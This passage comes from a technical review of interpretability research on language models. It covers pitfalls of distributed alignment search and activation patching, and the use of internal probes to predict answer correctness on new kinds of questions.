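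Wu and colleagues also take an interchange accuracy of 4.2% to mean that the method failed to find any relevant structure, because the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In their replication, DAS reached about 70% in the hidden state after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward block. They warn that a large percentage fall in the margin may mean little. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the margin falls by about half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part that shifts the margin by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points are sound, and reporting both interchange accuracy and the change in the margin would show which applies.

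In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, fitting a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only copy the other text's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on separate ones. Makelov and colleagues had done this for the sentences about Mary and John, using new names, objects and templates in the test set.

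The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as carrying a fact. In the two-coordinate example, one could say that both diagonals carry the relation, even though their opposite effects cancel when the whole vector changes. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is probably uncommon, and they found a misleading direction even after replacing the feed-forward block's weights with random ones. The cancellation is what matters for predicting ordinary answers, because it stops a change in the fact from altering the answer through this vector.

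They recommend applying methods like DAS to the hidden state itself, since everything a layer passes on at that token goes through it. Researchers should also swap the whole hidden state at the same place and compare the effects.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Learned directions often change answers more than whole-state patching does, and researchers have taken this as a sign that DAS isolates a fact especially well. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that it can happen for another reason. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let *w* measure how strongly each number in the state affects the answer margin. For small changes,

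effect of swapping the whole state ≈ *w*·Δ

effect of swapping along direction *d* ≈ (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

The effects of swapping along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole representation. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if the rest pushes the answer the opposite way. In the two-coordinate example, Δ is (2, 0) and *w* is (0, 1), so swapping along the two diagonals has effects of +1 and −1, and the whole swap has an effect of 0.

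The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(*w*·Δ + ‖*w*‖‖Δ‖)

The largest possible effect in the example is 1, and swapping along the first diagonal achieves it. In general, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the direction in which the state changes and the direction that later layers read. If those two directions are 60° apart, swapping along the halfway direction moves the margin 1.5 times as far as swapping the whole state. If they are 80° apart, it moves the margin about 3.4 times as far. Training that rewards larger effects will tend to find this halfway direction whether or not it isolates the fact.

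Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training objective. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they swapped film reviews and measured the margin between "terrible" and "great". At the last hidden state, a direction trained with the ordinary DAS objective moved the margin three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, as it did across 14 models. Ordinary DAS also had effects at some places inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

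Patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the hidden state lowered the margin by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole state. The direction may well carry the position of the name, but the extra 17 points aren't evidence that it does so more cleanly than the whole state. Whole-state patching is also an imperfect reference, because along with the fact it transfers anything else that differs between the texts, and some of that may oppose the fact's effect.

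### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally assumes that a fact occupies a linear subspace. The model might encode the fact in a more complicated way, so a researcher could instead transform the hidden state with an invertible function φ, swap part of the result and transform it back:

*h*′ = φ⁻¹(φ(*h*) with one part taken from φ(*h*_other))

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any such function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs give different hidden states and that the hidden states can produce every possible output. Roughly, if each description of a scene has its own hidden state, φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the description, compute what the answer should be after the swap and select a hidden state that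 produces it, even if the model never computed the relation.

The problem also occurs in practice. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. This is the swapping equivalent of a flexible probe that computes the fact itself. They also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed, so the complexity of the map required may be more informative about the model than the best accuracy any map can reach.

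Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. A linear map may miss a variable that the model uses, while a very flexible one can succeed regardless of what the model computes. One safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model and count only the improvement over it. Restricting the map to linear functions may also miss little in practice. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly.

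### States the model never produces

A swap combines two natural hidden states, but the result may not be natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates between enough states will produce points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

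They also compared natural states with states edited using mean differences, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS. With each method, the edited states differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other.

Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it becomes a problem if the unusual state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, as (0, 1) does in the two-coordinate example. An edit can also have side effects that appear only in situations the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a difference matters depends on the claim being made. For example, a change that never affects the answer could still mislead someone studying what an intermediate layer does.

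Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective that keeps swapped states close to natural states with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the difference between swapped and natural states without lowering interchange accuracy. A modified version improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. They present this as a first step. Keeping swapped states close to natural ones makes a misleading pathway less likely, but it doesn't show which pathway the model uses.

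Patching the whole state at one token inserts a state that occurred naturally, but combining it with the states at the other tokens can be unnatural. In the spatial example, the state at "cat" might encode that the dog is on the right while the word "left" still appears earlier in the input.

### A failed positive control and a successful swap

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tried both steering and swapping on Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Their puzzles have several candidate answers, and the model often names wrong ones in its reasoning. Just before it first named a wrong candidate, probes identified that candidate with 96.6% accuracy but the final answer with only 22.1%, close to guessing. An answer probe could therefore be detecting the name the model is about to write rather than its decision.

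This pattern didn't hold on multiple-choice questions with a different model and type of probe, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next option mentioned.

Han and colleagues tried to test the probe's signal by steering the model along the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. As a positive control, they first steered the model where it writes its answer. Changing the answer there should have been easy, but the steering changed none of 400 answers. The intervention was running, because elsewhere it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Following a rule they had set in advance, they declared the steering result uninterpretable.

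They then tried whole-state patching at layer 20, replacing the state just before one candidate's name with the state just before another candidate's name in the same piece of reasoning.

| Replacement state | Next name became the other candidate |
|---|---|
| From before the other candidate's name | 70.0% |
| From a random position | 8.6% |
| From before another mention of the same candidate | 0.6% |
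| Original state plus noise of matching size | 0.3% |

The controls show that the effect depended on which candidate the replacement state came from, not just on disturbing the model. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped runs, compared with 0.3% of runs without a swap.

Han and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from either result. A state just before a name has to contain whatever later layers need to produce that name, so the first result is largely expected. The second doesn't show that the final answer is insensitive to these states in general, because they didn't specify in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. The model also still had access to the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning after the swap. The lack of effect would be more informative if the same kind of swap at another position were shown to change the final answer.

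### Repairing wrong answers with another input's states

A swap can also test whether better hidden states would correct a wrong answer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed vision-language models a grid of cards describing items. In the larger grids, the models had to choose three items that fitted together and met limits on cost, weight, colour and type. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown them one at a time, but only 19.75% of its choices from eight items met all the conditions.

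The hidden states contained some information about the right choice. In four of the models, when there were eight items, probes for whether a particular item belonged to the solution had average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, while correctness probes reached only 0.52 to 0.61.

For the swaps, Dai and colleagues altered one item outside the solution so that it looked attractive but was still incompatible with the others. They kept the cases in which the model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. Then they ran the model on the altered grid while replacing the hidden states of every token in the prompt at one layer. The replacements came either from the matching unaltered grid or from an unrelated one. In 99 cases with four items, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave valid answers this often:

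| Layer (counting from 0) | States from the matching grid | States from an unrelated grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 0% |
| 27 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Matching states still corrected 87.9% of the answers at layer 24. The high rate at layer 0 is almost guaranteed, because replacing every prompt state that early is nearly the same as showing the model the unaltered grid, which it had already answered correctly. The sharp fall between layers 24 and 27 is more informative. Dai and colleagues didn't replace the states of the answer tokens, which still received information from the altered grid in the layers before the replacement. By layer 27, most of the information needed for the answer has probably already moved from the prompt to those tokens, so replacing the prompt states there comes too late.

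Replacing only the image tokens worked well in early layers and less well later, while replacing only the text tokens began to help in later layers. At layer 24, replacing either set alone with matching states raised the rate of valid answers by about 37 percentage points more than using unrelated states did. Replacing both raised it by 88 points. This fits the idea that attention gradually copies information from the image into the text tokens.

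The layer at which swaps stopped working varied between models, but the groups of cases were small. The other four models had between 34 and 60 cases with four items, and between 6 and 13 with eight. In every case, a single misleading item had caused the error, so the results may not apply to unaltered grids that a model gets wrong.

These swaps replace everything in the states, so they don't show whether the models use the information about the solution that the probes found. To test that, a researcher would have to swap only the part that encodes whether one item belongs to the solution, then check whether that item enters or leaves the model's answer as predicted.

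## Which internal measurements predict success on new kinds of question

A probe can help predict whether a model will answer correctly even if the model never uses what the probe detects. For example, a probe that only detects long, complicated descriptions could still indicate that an answer about left and right is likely to be wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues used correctness probes to choose which model should answer each maths problem, weighing the predicted chance of success against cost. On one benchmark, this matched the strongest option's 92% accuracy at 70% lower cost.

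An internal measurement that predicts correct answers on familiar questions may not do so on new kinds of question. For example, the link between long descriptions and wrong answers could disappear or reverse when the questions change. We have more reason to expect a probe's predictions to hold on new kinds of question if the probe detects something the answers depend on.

### Holding out whole types of question

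For the spatial descriptions, a researcher could train a correctness probe on questions about left and right and test it on questions about family trees:

1. Choose the probe's layer and token, and fit its weights, using only the training types.
2. Apply the probe unchanged to the type left out, and calculate its AUROC on those questions alone.
3. Do the same for three baselines: the model's confidence in its own answer, simple features of the question such as length, and a separate text model that reads only the question.
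4. Combine the baselines into one predictor, and check whether adding the probe's score improves it on the held-out type.
5. Repeat with each type left out in turn, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Scoring each question type separately matters because a probe can do well on a mixture just by detecting the type. Suppose a model gets 80% of trivia questions and 30% of maths questions right. A probe that detects only whether a question is trivia has an AUROC of 0.75 on an equal mixture, but 0.5 within each type.

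### Two predictors built on a known mechanism

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the representations a model uses predict its correctness better than other representations do. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that the model computes whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one.

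Their first method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange intervention turned into a predictor:

1. On ordinary prompts, use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries one of these intermediate results.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, perhaps with lira signs in place of dollar signs, and save that part of its hidden state.
3. Swap the saved part into the model's runs on *k* ordinary prompts that it answers correctly.
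4. Record how often the answer becomes the one that the swapped result implies. This share is the score.

A high score means that the new prompt produced a representation that works in the usual way, so the method predicts a correct answer.

The expected result can be taken from the model's own answer to the new prompt or worked out from the prompt itself. Suppose the model wrongly encodes the price as above the lower bound and answers accordingly. If the expected result comes from the model's answer, the swaps will carry the mistake over and the score will still be high. Working out the true result from the prompt would expose the mistake, but anyone who can do that for every step already knows the right answer.

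The second method, value probing, needs no swaps. It trains a linear classifier on the same subspace to identify the intermediate result, such as "above" or "below", and uses the classifier's highest probability as the score:

score(*h*) = maxᵢ P(value *i* | *h*)

The method predicts a correct answer more confidently when the classifier gives "above" a probability of 0.97 than when it gives 0.55. This should detect hidden states that fall between the classifier's two classes. It may miss states far from anything in the training data, because a linear classifier often becomes more confident the further a state is from its boundary.

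### Results on altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides the price task, they used tasks that involved picking the right name in sentences about people like Mary and John, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and following instructions. They changed the prompts for each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

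These are the AUROCs for one alteration of each task. The confidence column gives the best of four versions of that baseline:

| Alteration | Model's confidence | Correctness probe at last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
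| Facts with different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice with a distracting addition | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Instructions in other words | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings. Value probing was much less reliable. The scoring method also mattered. On the currency change, counterfactual simulation reached only 0.624 when it used the probability of the first few answer tokens instead of extracting the answer itself.

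The two new methods differ from ordinary probes in more than the representations they use. A better test of whether use matters is to train the same kind of correctness probe on different parts of the hidden states. These are the averages across the five original tasks and the ten altered settings:

| What the correctness probe reads | Original prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that carry the intermediate results | 0.90 | 0.78 |
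| Last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Parts that carry other information | 0.73 | 0.68 |

On the original prompts, the first two probes were almost equally good, so testing only on those prompts would have given little reason to prefer either. The gap on altered prompts supports the idea that representations a model uses are more robust predictors. The gap comes entirely from the price, name and factual tasks. On the other two tasks the probes scored almost the same, presumably because the intermediate result was already at the last prompt token. The reworded name task was an exception to the overall pattern, with the probe on other information scoring 0.749 and the probe on the intermediate results only 0.665.

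A causal role isn't enough to make a representation a good predictor. Some early-layer representations had interchange accuracies close to 100% but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the spatial example, a model might always encode the word "left" and make all its mistakes in later steps.

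### What it costs to know the mechanism

Counterfactual simulation and value probing both require someone to first propose a mechanism, the steps by which the model solves the task, and locate those steps using many pairs of prompts. Huang and colleagues relied on mechanisms that earlier studies had proposed and checked. Each prediction by counterfactual simulation takes *k* times as many passes through the model as writing an answer does. Value probing takes far less computation to run. Unlike a correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which may be rare.

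Knowing only part of a mechanism can still help predict success. For the multiple-choice questions, the only known mechanism was how the model handles the format, since the subjects ranged from abstract algebra to international law. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on the original questions, slightly below the model's confidence at 0.810, but it did better than confidence after the distracting addition.

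All ten alterations keep the task the same, so these results concern new versions of a familiar question. Knowing how a model compares prices doesn't let us predict whether it will correctly answer a question about a family tree.

### A direction learned from trivia

*No Answer Needed* tested predictions of correctness across subjects. For each of six models, it took hidden states from the end of each trivia question and found the mass-mean direction between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. It then applied this direction unchanged to other sets of questions.

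One baseline was a text-only predictor, trained on the same trivia questions but using vectors from a separate model that saw only the question. The other was to ask each model how confident it was, as a percentage. These are the average AUROCs across the six models:

| Questions | Direction | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (the training set) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
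| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text-only predictor was slightly better on trivia but worse on every other set except the word problems. This is good evidence that the direction contains information about the model's chances of success that the wording alone doesn't. That information probably concerns whether the model can recall an answer, because questions to which a model replied "I don't know" lay at the low end of the direction. The study counted those replies as wrong, so the direction predicts correctness partly by predicting when the model will decline to answer.

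The trivia direction worked well for questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" and failed only on word problems that take several steps. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions. Directions trained on those word problems predicted success on new ones, so the hidden states contained a relevant signal that the trivia direction didn't capture.

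A varied training set seems to help. Directions learned from the narrower sets were mostly at right angles to one another and often transferred poorly, which suggests that they relied on cues specific to each set. The number of examples mattered less, since training on 2,560 trivia questions gave about the same performance as training on the full set of more than 48,000.

But stated confidence is a weak baseline. The study didn't compare the direction with the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, so it doesn't show that the direction adds any information beyond them.

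### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A probe might predict success by estimating how hard a question is, but questions that are hard for people aren't always hard for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared human and model difficulty on problems from a school mathematics competition. They based human difficulty on students' results and model difficulty on the share of repeated attempts that the model got right.

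Linear probes recovered both human difficulty and model difficulty from the hidden states before the model began to answer. Across two maths models and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with three levels of effort, the probes' estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with model difficulty. Even so, the probe's estimate of model difficulty better predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B would succeed.

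Greater reasoning effort made the model more accurate, but its success became harder to predict:

| Rank correlation for GPT-OSS-20B | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model difficulty, linear probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model difficulty, word frequencies | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning makes it harder to read from the model's hidden states how difficult it finds a problem. That is plausible, because more of what decides the answer happens after the probe is applied. But the baseline that used only word frequencies fell by a similar proportion, which suggests that the success rates being predicted had also changed. They estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from five attempts, so the estimate could take only six values. As the model solves more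 problems on all five attempts, more problems tie, and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. Even a perfect measure of difficulty would then correlate less strongly with the estimated success rates.

The study's second measure has a similar problem. On three other maths benchmarks, the probe's average AUROC for predicting whether the majority answer was correct fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. One benchmark counts for a third of that average but has only 30 problems, and the model failed two of them at high effort. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, but it predicted the success rate far worse than the linear probe did (0.11 against 0.40). The study also didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works on code, or the reverse.

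### What a probe adds to the model's confidence

Measuring the probability a model gives its own output takes no extra computation, so a probe is most useful if it predicts errors that this probability misses. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) tested probes that predicted how badly a model would do on each next token of Wikipedia text. To measure how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for output confidence, Carmichael calculated a partial rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's loss, holding fixed the highest token probability and the length of the hidden state.

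With these controls, the correlation for GPT-2 fell from 0.549 to 0.282. Across 13 models from six families, they removed 58% of the correlation on average. Another test on GPT-2 also controlled for the output of a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer, and a correlation of about 0.10 remained. The probe therefore detected something that neither the output probability nor this network captured.

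The partial correlation was close to zero in some models. It was 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.091 for the 3B version and 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B. The eight sizes of Pythia share their training data, but the partial correlation was about 0.105 in the two models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. The larger of those two had a partial correlation of 0.314 early in training, so its architecture didn't prevent the signal from forming.

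Carmichael's title overstates this evidence. The paper reports *p* = 0.036 for the gap between the two low Pythia models and the rest, but this test would give the same *p*-value whichever two models scored lowest. A better measure is the probability that the two lowest would share their numbers of layers and heads by chance, which is about 7%, because two of the 28 possible pairs do. A third model with the same architecture, trained on the data with duplicates removed, also scored low, which strengthens the case. But Mistral 7B has the same width and numbers of layers and heads as Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 0.313, so training must matter too, as Carmichael acknowledges.

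Loss on Wikipedia tokens also differs from accuracy on questions. Carmichael applied the probes, without retraining, to three question-answering tasks in three models. The probe and the model's confidence each flagged 20% of the questions. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, 10.9% to 13.4% of all wrong answers were flagged by the probe but not by confidence.

Flagging questions at random might catch as many of the errors missed by the model's confidence as the probe did. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of a set of medical questions wrong, and its confidence flagged 20% of the questions. If its confidence were a perfect guide, those flags would catch half of the errors, and flagging a random 20% of questions would catch a fifth of the remaining half, or 10% of all errors. If its confidence were useless, random flagging would add 16%. The probe added 13.4%, which is within this range.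 The probes also barely distinguished right from wrong among the models' confident answers to questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reached a more favourable result with probes trained directly on whether claims were true. They tested 15 models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they kept the half of the claims on which the model's Yes/No answer was most confident, then compared the probe's AUROC with that of the model's own confidence:

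| Dataset | Median gain, mass-mean probe | Median gain, logistic regression | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.18 | +0.30 | 39% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | +0.051 | +0.019 | 26% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | +0.008 | +0.073 | 18% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | +0.021 | +0.116 | 17% |

The gain on TruthfulQA was positive for all 15 models with both kinds of probe. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that probes help most where a model is often confidently wrong.

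The gains behind these medians vary widely between models. On the film reviews, the gain for GPT-J was about 0.5, which is possible only if its own answers ranked the claims no better than guessing. For the largest model, the gain on TruthfulQA was only 0.03 or 0.06. The probes also had the advantage of labelled claims from the same dataset, so this comparison doesn't show that they would help on a new kind of claim.

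A separate experiment did test new datasets, using detectors trained on pairs of models to find false claims that both models' probes had accepted. With mass-mean probes, the average AUROC was 0.82 within a dataset and 0.64 on a dataset left out of training. Detectors tested on a left-out dataset did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 cases, with an AUROC as low as 0.11. The truth probes were also retrained for this test, so either the probes or the detectors could have caused the drop.

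### A difficulty probe that reversed

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict whether a model that had solved a maths problem would still respond correctly to rewritten versions, including one with an added contradiction that made the problem impossible.

One study trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict how long Qwen3.5-4B would reason about each one, as a measure of difficulty. Easier competition problems were more robust. The probes made the right prediction in 28 of 34 combinations of model and problem, compared with 24 for a baseline based on problem length. Their AUC was 0.88, but a difficulty predictor based on word frequencies reached 0.87, so this small set can't show that the hidden states were needed. The probes did predict reasoning length much better on held-out olympiad problems, with rank correlations of about 0.78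 against 0.60.

On a larger set of problems from another benchmark, the relationship reversed and the AUC fell to 0.35. This is probably because a different kind of rewriting determined most of the labels there, and it covered 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. The original pattern returned on the 39 problems without that kind of rewriting, although Ishraq and colleagues chose this subset after seeing the reversal. A probe can therefore still measure difficulty correctly but fail to predict success when difficulty relates to success differently in a new set of problems.

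### Steering the difficulty direction

Ishraq and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction that predicts its reasoning length. They pre-registered the test, meaning that they fixed the plan before running it. At layer 15 of Qwen3.5-4B, they pushed the hidden state of every prompt token two standard deviations along the direction, then let the model solve 60 problems twice under each condition:

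| Push | Change in the probe's reading at later layers | Change in log reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "long" | +0.187 | −0.003 |
| Towards "short" | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 |

The push reached later layers and changed the probe's reading as intended, but the reasoning stayed the same length. If length had changed one for one with the reading, the two opposite pushes would have produced a difference of 0.26 to 0.37. The observed difference was 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.099 to 0.111. This interval rules out an effect of the expected size, but not one that made the reasoning about 10% longer. Accuracy didn't change either, so the push hadn't simply damaged the model.

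This null result is more informative than most because the researchers stated in advance what they would test and showed that the edit persisted. But they had no positive control and tried only one layer and one edit strength. The probe needed at least 20 dimensions per layer to predict difficulty well, so the model could be using information about difficulty from a larger subspace that an edit along one direction barely affects.
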